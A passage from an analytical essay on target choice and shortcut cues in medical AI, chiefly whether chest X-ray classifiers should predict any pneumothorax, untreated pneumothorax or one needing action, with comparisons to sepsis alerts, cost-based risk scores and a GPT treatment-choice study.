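It's hard to think of any question for which some cues would be legitimate. One example is the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right, which looks different at different hospitals. Zech and colleagues found this cue when they tested pneumonia models on 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network told NIH and Mount Sinai images apart more than 99.9% of the time. The token helped, although the network could also identify the hospital from most other regions of the image.

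The hospital helped predict the label because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A model trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within NIH and 0.815 in Indiana.

Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the prevalence at the two hospitals, using 10,000 patients from each and keeping the overall rate at 5%.

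| Pneumonia in the training data | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the hospital revealed about the label, the better the model appeared to be on familiar data and the worse it did elsewhere.

A different target could make the letter on the token a legitimate cue, but not the token's style. The style identifies the hospital, which does change the odds of pneumonia, so it might help someone who had to sort a pile of X-rays from both places. But staff at a single hospital already know where they work and see much the same style on every X-ray, so it can't help them decide which patient to see first. If the target were "pneumothorax on the right side", a model would have a good reason to read the "R", but still no reason to use the token's style as a clue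 to the hospital. An "R" can also mislead by identifying an image's source within one collection. Pedersen and colleagues noticed that images from one X-ray machine in the PadChest dataset have an "R" in the corner, which a model could use to recognise the machine.

Surgical ink is more like the drain. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) examined how violet ink affected a neural network approved in Europe as a medical device. Studies like this have found that ink beside harmless moles can lead a model to rate them as more suspicious, producing more false alarms.

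The ink, like the drain, appears in the image because a clinician has recognised something. But the ink records a doctor's suspicion and is not a treatment, and a model meant to give a second opinion on the mole has little value if it repeats that suspicion.

Changing the target can make the ink less misleading, though it doesn't make the ink useful. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a model that distinguishes melanomas that have grown into the deeper skin from those confined to the surface layer. Every lesion in the study was a melanoma that needed removal, so the researchers kept the images with markings and judged that the ink was probably less of a problem than in earlier work. They still saw a risk that doctors might outline thicker melanomas more often.

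The ink could be useful for some targets. For example, a system could search photographs of a patient's whole back for suspicious moles that nobody has marked yet, much like searching for untreated pneumothoraces. This target would make little sense for close-ups of a single mole, because somebody has already picked that mole out.

Hospitals use ordinary chest X-rays both to find new pneumothoraces and to check on patients who already have a drain. The two kinds of image can end up in the same queue, so the drain example doesn't depend on such a special setting.

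## Is "pneumothorax present" the wrong thing to predict?

The argument that it is starts from what a pneumothorax detector is for. Hospitals mainly want one to speed up care, by moving a suspicious X-ray up the radiologist's queue or catching a case that somebody overlooked. Graf and colleagues, for example, tried out their system by searching a large collection of chest X-rays for missed pneumothoraces. The rest of the argument has four steps:

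1. If a patient has a drain for a pneumothorax, a doctor already knows about it, because somebody decided to put the drain in.
2. An alert about this patient can't make the diagnosis come any sooner.
3. The label "pneumothorax" still counts the patient as a positive, the same as someone whose lung collapsed an hour ago and whose X-ray nobody has read.
4. Treated patients supply most of the positive images in archives such as ChestX-ray14, so a model can get most of its score from patients who gain little from an alert.

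Oakden-Rayner and colleagues supplied most of these premises in 2019. They described untreated pneumothoraces as life-threatening and treated ones as usually benign, and they called the drain a "healthcare process variable", meaning it reflects what the hospital did. They worried that a regulator might approve a model on its overall score even though it failed the patients who needed it. They classed the drain as a spurious correlate and recommended measuring performance on each subclass, but they didn't propose a new target. Researchers have mostly kept the presence target since then. Pedersen and colleagues still use it in 2026, and so do Kina and Petersen, who count a SIIM-ACR image as positive if annotators outlined any pneumothorax on it, treated or not.

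The argument depends heavily on its premise about purpose. Presence is the right target for a researcher counting how many biopsies cause a pneumothorax, who wants the treated cases included, and for a doctor checking whether a lung has re-expanded, who wants to know about any remaining air. Step 2 also has exceptions, since drains can fail. "Life-threatening" is too strong for untreated cases in general, because most stable patients with a small pneumothorax never need a drain.

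Another result from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues shows how much the purpose matters. They tested a model that sorts bone X-rays into normal and abnormal, where metal hardware from earlier surgery counts as abnormal. Its AUC was 0.98 for hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. This 0.22 gap is wider than the 0.17 gap they found for pneumothorax, but they judged the gaps by their consequences for patients. They thought this one was unlikely to matter clinically because degenerative disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding.

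### False labels and true labels

A wrong target is easy to confuse with wrong labels, which these datasets also have. If the target is visible air, the label "pneumothorax" is wrong for an X-ray that shows a drain beside a fully expanded lung, and a radiologist who looked at the image would correct it. The same label is correct for an X-ray that shows a drain and two centimetres of air, and radiologists would agree with it, but it doesn't help someone decide which patient to see first.

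The radiologists who reviewed the SIIM-ACR images could correct false labels, but they would have left the label on the X-ray with two centimetres of air unchanged because it was already correct. More careful labelling, more readers or a larger test set would only give a more precise measure of how well a model predicts whether a pneumothorax is present.

Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) advises developers to write down the ideal target, and the decision it should guide, before they use any data. The large chest X-ray collections instead started with existing reports, which determined the target.

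### An example with 10,000 X-rays

The following numbers are invented, but their proportions are plausible for a hospital archive. For now, we assume that every drain in the top row was placed to treat the pneumothorax in the same image.

| | Drain | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| No pneumothorax | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

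When the target is whether a pneumothorax is present, 5% of all images are positive. The share is 29.6% (400/1,350) among images with a drain and 1.2% (100/8,650) among those without, so a drain is strong evidence for a positive label.

If the target is untreated pneumothorax, only the 100 images in the top right are positive. The share of positives is now zero among images with a drain and still 1.2% among those without. The drain is therefore now evidence against the label instead of for it, even though the images are the same.

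A program that detects drains perfectly and nothing else would have an AUC of 0.85 for the presence target, where 80% of positives and 10% of negatives have a drain. It would rank the positive higher in 72% of positive-negative pairs and tie in 26%, with ties counting half. For the untreated target, its AUC would be only 0.43. No positive image has a drain, so the program would never rank a positive above a negative. Positives would tie with the 8,550 of 9,900 negatives that have no drain and rank below the rest.

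Reversing the program's scores, so that images without a drain rank higher, would give an AUC of only 0.57, because most people without a drain have nothing wrong with their lungs. If the target is untreated pneumothorax, the drain can help a model rule patients out, but the model still has to find the pneumothorax in the lung.

The wrong-target argument is clearest for a model that doesn't use the drain at all. Suppose a model takes no shortcut and flags exactly the 500 images with a pneumothorax from the appearance of the lung alone. Its AUC for the presence target is 1. But 400 of the flagged images show patients who already have a drain, so staff would open four images of treated cases for every untreated one. AUC alone would barely reveal this problem. The model's AUC for the untreated target is still 0.98, because the 400 treated images make up only 4% of the negatives.

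### When the available labels are the wrong ones

Developers often have only presence labels. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) studied models that have to learn from a proxy, a label that stands in for the outcome people care about. They prove that giving such a model all the available information, as is usually advised, can worsen its predictions of the true outcome. Leaving out a feature improves those predictions if, given the model's other features, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse.

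Their main example is arrest as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but only one lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again, but has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer offences to build up a given record where there are more police. A model trained on arrests as a proxy for crime will therefore wrongly rate that person as the higher risk.

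The drain fits this pattern if the presence of pneumothorax is the proxy and untreated pneumothorax is the true outcome. The next table applies the idea to the 10,000 X-rays, using simple models whose only input, if any, is whether an image shows a drain. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a positive and the true label for untreated pneumothorax (1 or 0), so lower is better.

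| Training labels | Does the model know about the drain? | Prediction with a drain | Prediction without a drain | Error on the untreated target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Yes | 29.6% | 1.2% | 0.0217 |
| Presence | No | 5% | 5% | 0.0115 |
| Untreated | Yes | 0% | 1.2% | 0.0099 |

With presence labels, hiding the drain nearly halves the error, even though the model then predicts 5% for everyone. The model does best with the drain visible when the labels are untreated labels. So even someone who thinks the target is wrong has a reason to hide the drain until better labels are available.

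A real classifier also uses the lung's appearance, and the more clearly the lung is visible, the less the drain adds to a prediction that a pneumothorax is present. The opposite-correlations version of the proof also assumes that the feature shifts the prediction by a fixed amount. That is unlikely to hold exactly for a neural network, so the proof is only a useful guide for an image classifier.

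### A drain placed for fluid

The main reply to the wrong-target argument is that an alarm on any of the 950 images with a drain and no pneumothorax is wrong under either target, because there is no pneumothorax, treated or untreated. These patients typically had a drain to remove fluid from around the lung.

The program that only detects drains wrongly flags all 950. It also misses all 100 pneumothoraces without a drain, which are positive under either target, so it makes 1,050 errors under the presence target. Switching to the untreated target, which is the better one, raises the total to 1,450 because the program's 400 alarms for treated patients also become errors.

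I find this reply convincing within its limits. A drain carries real information about treatment, but that doesn't mean existing classifiers use the information well. They raise the score when they detect a drain, whereas a classifier meant to find untreated pneumothorax should lower it.

A supporter of the untreated target could reply that new labels would remove the incentive to flag drains. All 1,350 images with a drain would be negatives, so a retrained model should stop raising false alarms over fluid drains. That is an advantage, but the model could still miss an untreated pneumothorax on one side when there is a fluid drain on the other. If 10 of the 400 images with both a drain and a pneumothorax are like this, there are 110 untreated cases. A model that classifies every image without a drain correctly but labels every image with a drain negative would miss those 10, or 9% of the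 total, and still have an AUC of 0.95. To detect them, the model would have to distinguish drains treating a pneumothorax from drains treating fluid, which may not be possible from a single image.

### Testing for each fault

A model can therefore misuse the drain, have the wrong target, or both. The table assumes that the hospital wants to find untreated pneumothoraces.

| Model | Misuses the drain | Wrong target |
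|---|---|---|
| Trained on presence labels, detects only drains | Yes | Yes |
| Trained on presence labels, reads the lung perfectly and ignores drains | No | Yes |
| Trained on untreated labels, clears every patient with a drain | Yes | No |
| Trained on untreated labels, checks what the drain is treating | No | No |

Researchers can test whether a model misuses the drain by comparing patients with and without drains who have the same correct answer. For example, among patients with no pneumothorax, those with a fluid drain shouldn't get higher scores than those without one. The comparison has to account for other differences between the two groups.

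Developers can test the target without building a model, by imagining one that reproduces the labels perfectly and asking what staff would do with its output. In the example, staff would get 500 alarms, 400 of them about patients already on treatment. With real data, clinicians could review a sample of positive images and record how often an alert would have given the team new information.

A good result on the drain test is little evidence that the target is the right one. The classifier that Zhao and colleagues rebuilt with a coding agent relied far less on drains than before, but its target was still any pneumothorax, treated or not.

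### Health costs as a stand-in for need

The best-known case of a wrong target in medicine comes from outside imaging. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year. This help was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

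The team had data from one large hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than White patients, with averages of 4.8 and 3.8. If the scores had reflected illness equally well for both groups, the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

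The cost figures were accurate, but hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients because Black patients had less access to care. On average in the study, Black patients had 1.90 active conditions and their care cost $8,442 a year, compared with 1.20 conditions and $7,540 for White patients. Spending per condition was very roughly $4,400 for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate the needs of people who had received less care.

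The presence label has a similar weakness, because it too comes from records of patients the hospital has already cared for. But cost is itself a measure of treatment, whereas pneumothorax is a disease, and treatment affects the data through the drain and the repeated X-rays. Removing a feature from the cost model wouldn't have fixed it, because it predicted the wrong thing. With pneumothorax, removing the drain's influence at least stops false alarms on patients whose drains were placed to remove fluid.

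Obermeyer and colleagues also point out that need is itself a stand-in for benefit. A health system would ideally predict how much each patient would benefit from the programme, and it assumes that the sickest will benefit most. Predicting untreated pneumothorax relies on much the same assumption. Some patients without a drain have a small pneumothorax that their doctors are already watching, and an alert would not help them.

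### Sepsis alerts before and after treatment

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early antibiotics can save lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the health records company Epic Systems, repeatedly calculates a risk score for each hospital patient. Its first version used antibiotics as a predictor, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested that version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, but 660 of those 843 had received timely antibiotics anyway. An alert might have sped up treatment for the other 183, or about one in 38 of the 6,971 stays with an alert.

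Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the study's senior author said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes, which he thought didn't capture what matters to hospitals or patients.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect of timing directly. They scored the model on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, using three successively earlier cut-offs. The earliest was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, taken as the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

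| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians showed any suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Stopping at the formal onset of sepsis was too late, because in 85% of the sepsis cases clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, meaning that the model's inputs contain traces of the answer, in this case the clinicians' orders.

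Not all of the drop in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47 comes from leakage, since earlier predictions are harder and have less information available. The team checked this with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The harder task may therefore account for 0.09 of the 0.15 drop, and reliance on clinicians' actions for the rest. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and reported benefits for patients.

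A model can pass this test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.80 to 0.90 for those made before clinicians showed any suspicion. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) ran the same version silently at another health system, so the scores couldn't influence treatment. Counting only predictions made before antibiotic or blood culture orders made little difference, but counting only those made before the first lactate order reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75 under the sepsis definition used for training.

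Dutta and colleagues also evaluated the same scores against three standard definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The model and patients were the same each time, so the differences in AUC come entirely from the choice of target.

Treatment also affects who counts as having sepsis. The definition that Wong, Currey and colleagues used requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised counts as a negative. The recorded onset may also come too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the time this definition gives.

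Chest X-ray labels taken from reports have the same gap. If the radiologist missed a pneumothorax, the report doesn't mention it, and text mining labels the image negative. These are the cases a detector should catch. Separating treated from untreated positives won't recover them, so somebody has to look at the images again.

The comparison with sepsis has limits. Hospital records show when each order was made, so researchers can discard everything after treatment began, but a single X-ray has no such timeline. A drain also usually means that doctors have made a diagnosis, whereas a blood culture may reflect only a suspicion. Finally, early sepsis cases provide less evidence of the disease, but in Munich the pneumothoraces without a drain were about as large as those with one. The "harder task" explanation is therefore weaker for pneumothorax than for sepsis.

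### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Treatment can distort a target even when the model has no record of the treatment. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method.

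Another system in the project produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' risk.

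The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what other similar patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression instead. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 patients from the project, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also got faster or more aggressive care.

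The labels were true here as well, since they recorded who had died. In a conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana accepts that asthmatics have less risk, but "only if we treat them quickly and aggressively". In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, although it needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who get the usual care, but an admitting doctor wants to know what would happen to them without a hospital bed. The records can't show that for patients who always got one.

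The drain raises the scores of patients who have already been treated, which can push people who need attention too far down the queue. Asthma could have a similar effect by lowering the scores of patients who needed care.

However, asthma is part of the patient's history from before treatment, and the model had no direct sign of intensive care comparable to a drain on an X-ray, so the asthma problem is harder to repair. Caruana and colleagues mention deleting the asthma feature or changing its weight by hand, but deleting it would only stop asthma itself from lowering the risk score, and related features such as wheezing might still lower it somewhat. They also mention relabelling every asthma patient as a death, which would confuse receiving care with dying. Few asthma patients in the data had gone without aggressive treatment, so a model could learn little about their real risk. By contrast,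 X-ray archives contain images of pneumothoraces taken before the drain went in, which radiologists can find and label.

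## Does a drain mean that no action is needed?

The untreated target counts a pneumothorax as positive only if it has no drain. This suits a hospital that wants to know who needs attention, provided that drained patients are taken care of and undrained patients are not. Clinical studies show exceptions to both assumptions.

A third option is the action target, "a pneumothorax is present that calls for a change in care now", whether or not a drain is in place. The change might be inserting a first drain, adding a second, repositioning the existing one or calling a surgeon. If nobody knew about the pneumothorax, the change might just be a decision to monitor it.

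### Drains that don't do their job

Takeda, Kasai and colleagues (2024), in *Complications Rate and a Multidimensional Analysis of Their Causes of Tube Thoracostomy*, reviewed 169 drain insertions at a university hospital in Chiba, Japan. Six drains (3.6%) kinked or blocked within 24 hours, and all six patients needed another tube. Four more drains slipped out and three ended up outside the chest cavity, bringing the mechanical failures to 13 (7.7%). Pneumothorax was the reason for 105 of the insertions, and fluid for the other 64. If all six blocked drains were for pneumothorax, the blockage rate in that group was 5.7%.

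Takeda and colleagues write that these six patients needed the second tube for "untreated pneumothorax". So chest physicians can call a pneumothorax untreated while a drain is in the chest. But an annotator who applied the untreated target literally would label all six patients negative.

Air can also remain when nobody has reported a fault with the tube. Maly, Mokotedi and colleagues (2022), in *Interpleural location of chest drain on ultrasound excludes pneumothorax*, studied intensive care patients in Prague with severe lung failure from Covid-19. They used ultrasound to check 106 pneumothoraces after drainage and found remaining air in 26 (24.5%). Some patients had more than one pneumothorax, so the share of patients with remaining air may differ. Most patients were on ventilators, and the rate is probably lower on an ordinary ward.

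Air on ultrasound doesn't always call for action either, and Maly and colleagues don't report how many of the 26 cases led to another procedure. They do warn that a ventilator, which pushes air into the lungs under pressure, can easily enlarge a leftover pneumothorax. They also warn that a frontal X-ray can miss it, because air collects at the front of the chest when a patient lies on their back.

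Other studies and guidelines also indicate that drains often need follow-up. *Inserting With Care* (Jones, Chah and colleagues, 2026) audited 117 drains in trauma patients at an Australian hospital and found that ten didn't work because of their position and six became dislodged. The French *SPLF/SMFU/SRLF/SFAR/SFCTCV Guidelines for the management of patients with primary spontaneous pneumothorax* (Jouneau, Ricard and colleagues, 2023) put the immediate success rate of drains at about 68%. The *British Thoracic Society Guideline for pleural disease* (Roberts, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) recommends seeking a surgeon's advice if air is still leaking after five to seven days of drainage or the lung fails to re-expand.

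A supporter of the untreated target could reply that an alert would add little, because patients with drains are usually in hospital, where staff check the tube and often notice a problem before the next X-ray. That is a fair point, but it's weaker than the original argument that a doctor already knows about the pneumothorax. A doctor who diagnosed the pneumothorax may not know that the tube has since become blocked.

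### After the drain comes out

Records from 27 UK centres cover 791 admissions in which doctors drained a spontaneous pneumothorax (one not explained by an injury or procedure). The pneumothorax recurred within 30 days in 103 of them (13.0%). In about a third of the admissions, doctors temporarily clamped the drain to see whether air built up again. It did in 24 cases. The test found no leak in the other 234, but 35 of those (15.0%) had a recurrence.

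These recurrences are a reason not to treat "drained" as a permanent status. But a recurrence after removal usually appears on an X-ray with no drain, so it isn't evidence that patients need action while the drain is in.

Most air that remains after a drain is removed needs no new drain, as in the study by Diaz and colleagues. Jones and colleagues recorded 20 pneumothoraces and 16 collections of blood after removal, and only about 30% of these led to another drain. *Prospective Comparison of Short vs Long Chest Tube Water Seal Trial* (van Veen, Michetti and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of injured patients, compared shorter and longer trials without suction before removal. Doctors had to put a drain back in 6.3% of patients after a short trial and 9.7% after a long one.

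The untreated target is also unclear once a drain has been removed. If a thin rim of air remains an hour later, the literal answer is negative, because this pneumothorax has been treated with a drain. But the X-ray shows air and no drain, so an annotator who has only the image would label it positive. If the air returns three weeks later, someone has to decide whether it counts as the same pneumothorax.

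### Patients who can do without a drain

The main evidence for leaving a sizeable pneumothorax alone is *Conservative versus interventional treatment for spontaneous pneumothorax*, a 2020 randomised trial by Brown, Ball and colleagues. It included 316 patients aged 14 to 50 with a first moderate or large pneumothorax on one side and no known lung disease. Of the 162 assigned to observation, 137 (84.6%) never had a procedure. The other 25 had one for reasons the team had set out in advance.

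Among patients with complete data, the lung re-expanded within eight weeks in 118 of 125 (94.4%) under observation and 129 of 131 (98.5%) with a drain. Brown and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept a difference of up to 9 percentage points. The difference was 4.1 points, with a confidence interval that reached 8.6, so observation met that limit. When they counted patients whose later data were missing as treatment failures, the difference rose to 11.0 points and observation no longer met it. Brown and colleagues call the evidence "modest". Patients under observation also had fewer serious adverse events and fewer recurrences.

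The median time until the X-ray was clear was 30 days under observation and 16 days with a drain, according to a summary by Kulkarni, a hospital physician at Northwestern University. A patient under observation could therefore have several X-rays over a month that show a pneumothorax, no drain and no reason to change the patient's care. The untreated target would count all of them as positive.

In the same trial, assignment to a drain didn't make later action less likely. *Comparison of Observation Alone Versus Interventional Procedures*, a review of such studies, reports that 39 of the 154 patients in the drain group (25%) had a further intervention, while 15% of the observed patients had any procedure at all.

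However, these patients were fairly well. Jouneau and colleagues note that the trial enrolled only 316 of the 2,637 people screened. Those enrolled had typically had the pneumothorax for about 40 hours, and their median scores for breathlessness and pain were 1 and 2 out of 10. The trial provides little evidence about patients who are struggling to breathe or have diseased lungs.

The evidence for injured patients is observational. *Conservative management in traumatic pneumothoraces* followed 602 patients, 277 of whom initially had no drain. Of these, 252 never needed one, including 56 of the 62 who were on a ventilator when admitted. Doctors chose whom to observe, so the result partly reflects their judgement. CoMiTED, a British trial designed for 750 patients, randomly assigns injured patients to an immediate drain or careful monitoring.

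### One X-ray, two guidelines

British and French guidelines disagree about large pneumothoraces in patients without known lung disease who feel reasonably well.

| Guideline | What it advises |
|---|---|
| British (Roberts and colleagues) | Doctors can consider observation "regardless of size" if the patient has few or no symptoms |
| French (Jouneau and colleagues) | Doctors should remove the air if the gap runs along the whole side of the lung and is at least 2 cm wide at mid-lung level; they can observe smaller ones |

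A 25-year-old with a 3 cm gap and hardly any symptoms might go home without a procedure in Bristol but have the air removed in Rennes. Both guidelines leave room for judgement. The British recommendation for observation is conditional and based on consensus, and it replaced earlier advice in which size was a reason to intervene. *Joint ERS/EACTS/ESTS clinical practice guidelines on adults* (2024), from three European societies for lung medicine and chest surgery, also conditionally recommends observation for stable patients with few symptoms.

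Labels for "needs a drain" would therefore depend on the country and the year. The action target is somewhat more stable, because doctors in both countries would want to know about a new 3 cm gap even if they treated it differently.

The European guideline also strongly recommends needle aspiration over a drain as the first treatment for these patients. The doctor inserts a needle or thin tube, draws the air out through it, and then removes it, so a later X-ray shows no sign of treatment. As more hospitals follow this advice, the absence of a drain will become weaker evidence that a patient has not been treated.

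### Drains for fluid

A drain placed for fluid is little guide to whether there is a pneumothorax. In Chiba, 64 of the 169 insertions (38%) were for fluid, most often caused by cancer. In the Australian trauma audit, 12 of the 117 drains were for blood alone. Roberts and colleagues recommend draining fluid around an infected lung if the fluid's pH is 7.2 or lower and there is enough of it to insert the tube safely. They also describe long-term catheters for fluid caused by cancer. These catheters can stay in for more than 100 days when the lung can't fully expand. Such a patient could have months of X-rays that show a tube and no pneumothorax.

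Patients with a fluid drain can still develop a pneumothorax. In Prague, 25 of the 106 pneumothoraces followed either the insertion of a line into a blood vessel or a needle procedure to remove fluid. If air appears on the same side as a fluid drain, the drain might remove it or might be in the wrong place to do so, and we can't tell which just from the presence of the drain.

### Six patients and three targets

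The table gives each target's answer for six example patients.

| Patient | Presence target | Untreated target | Action target |
|---|---|---|---|
| New large collapse, no drain | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least an urgent assessment |
| Small collapse, already known, unchanged and without symptoms | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drained, lung fully re-expanded | No | No | No |
| Drained, but the pneumothorax is getting bigger | Yes | No | Yes |
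| Drain just removed, thin rim of air left | Yes | No by definition, but the image suggests yes | Usually no, unless the air increases or symptoms develop |
| Drain for fluid only, no air | No | No | No |

The third patient may be ready to have the drain removed, which is a change in care, but the answer is still no because the pneumothorax is gone. The untreated target gives the wrong priority to the second and fourth patients. The second causes an unnecessary alert, which wastes a few minutes. The error on the fourth is more serious, because the model would label a patient who is getting worse as negative.

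In the earlier example of 10,000 X-rays, 400 showed a pneumothorax and a drain, 100 showed a pneumothorax and no drain, and 950 showed only a drain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 of the 400 and 60 of the 100 call for a change in care. A model that predicted the untreated target perfectly would flag 100 images, 60 of them correctly, and miss the 40 patients with drains who needed action. If only 8 of the 400 needed action, it would miss 8 of 68 patients, or 12%. A perfect presence model would miss nobody, but staff would have to look at 500 images.

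The drain's relationship to the action target also depends on which images we compare:

| Images compared | Need action, with a drain | Need action, without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 40 of 1,350 (3.0%) | 60 of 8,650 (0.7%) |
| Only those with a pneumothorax | 40 of 400 (10%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Across all images, action is more likely to be needed when there is a drain, because most people without one have healthy lungs, but among people with a pneumothorax, action is less likely to be needed when there is a drain. A model that always raised its score for a drain, or always lowered it, would do badly on one of these comparisons. To predict the action target well, it would have to judge whether there is air around the lung and whether the drain is removing it adequately.

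### What a single X-ray leaves out

Suppose an X-ray shows a drain and a 2 cm gap. If the gap was 4 cm yesterday, the treatment is working, but if it was half a centimetre, something has gone wrong. The two patients could have identical images today, so an annotator would need the earlier images to give each the right action label. Change over time also matters for patients without a drain. Jouneau and colleagues recommend sending a patient with a small pneumothorax home only if, among other conditions, the examination and the X-ray are unchanged after four hours.

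Symptoms matter as well, particularly in the British guideline, where one patient may be observed and another treated because their symptoms differ, even if their gaps are the same size. An X-ray doesn't show pain or how breathless someone feels.

The drain's position is partly visible on an X-ray, but Maly and colleagues found that the X-ray alone wasn't enough to judge it. They divided the length of drain visible inside the chest by the length doctors had inserted, which they calculated from the depth marking on the drain. A ratio near 1 means the drain lies roughly flat across the image. A low ratio means it looks foreshortened, perhaps because it runs towards the back of the chest, away from the air at the front.

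One patient had a drain on each side. On the right, the ratio of visible to inserted drain length was 0.97, and ultrasound found no remaining air. On the left, only about 10 cm of the 21 cm inserted was visible, a ratio of 0.49, and ultrasound found a pneumothorax. Across the study, the median ratio was 0.99 when the lung had fully expanded and 0.76 when air remained.

The ratio requires a number that someone must read off the tube at the bedside. The two measures taken from the X-ray alone, the visible length of the drain and its angle, didn't differ significantly between the groups. Another bedside sign, air still leaking through the drain, was more informative. Air remained in the chest in 14 of the 33 cases with a leak and 12 of the 73 without one. With only 26 cases of remaining air, the study could easily have missed a weaker signal in the image. Still, developers who want action labels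 will probably need patient records as well as radiologists, and a model may need some of the information in those records when it runs.

### Asking GPT to choose the treatment

*Chest X-Ray evaluation using GPT for tube thoracostomy or conservative care* (Günsoy, Aykut and colleagues, 2026) did test a model on a treatment decision. The study used GPT-5.2 Instant, an OpenAI model that accepts images, on X-rays from 101 adults with a confirmed spontaneous pneumothorax at an emergency department in Van, Turkey. All the X-rays were taken before any drain was placed. GPT also received each patient's age and sex, and a fixed prompt. It had to report the side of the pneumothorax and its depth at the top of the lung, and choose between a drain and conservative care.

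The team compared GPT's choice with what doctors did in the first 24 hours. GPT chose a drain for 46 of the 53 patients who got one and conservative care for 45 of the 48 who didn't, an overall accuracy of 90.1%. Two of the three patients for whom it wrongly chose a drain got one later. In the seven cases where it wrongly chose conservative care, it had usually underestimated the size. Its median depth for these cases was 2.0 cm, compared with the radiologist's 4.0 cm.

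Size alone could explain much of this accuracy. By the radiologist's measurements, the median depth was 5.0 cm in patients who got a drain and 1.5 cm in those treated conservatively. At least three quarters of the drained patients had depths of 4 cm or more, and at least three quarters of the others had depths of 2 cm or less. A rule to drain anything over 3 cm would therefore have matched the doctors' decisions in at least 75% of each group.

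The 90.1% measures agreement with one hospital's practice, which Günsoy and colleagues acknowledge isn't an absolute measure of severity. If doctors there drained some large pneumothoraces that the British guideline would allow them to observe, GPT's choice to drain them too counted as correct. The model had no information about symptoms, oxygen needs or other illnesses, which may explain some of its disagreements with the doctors.

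The task was also narrower than the action target. GPT didn't have to find the pneumothorax, and a newly diagnosed patient may still need attention even if conservative care is chosen. None of the patients had a drain yet, so the study didn't test whether GPT could tell that a drain had failed and the patient needed another.

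## What is lost when a model is made to ignore the drain?

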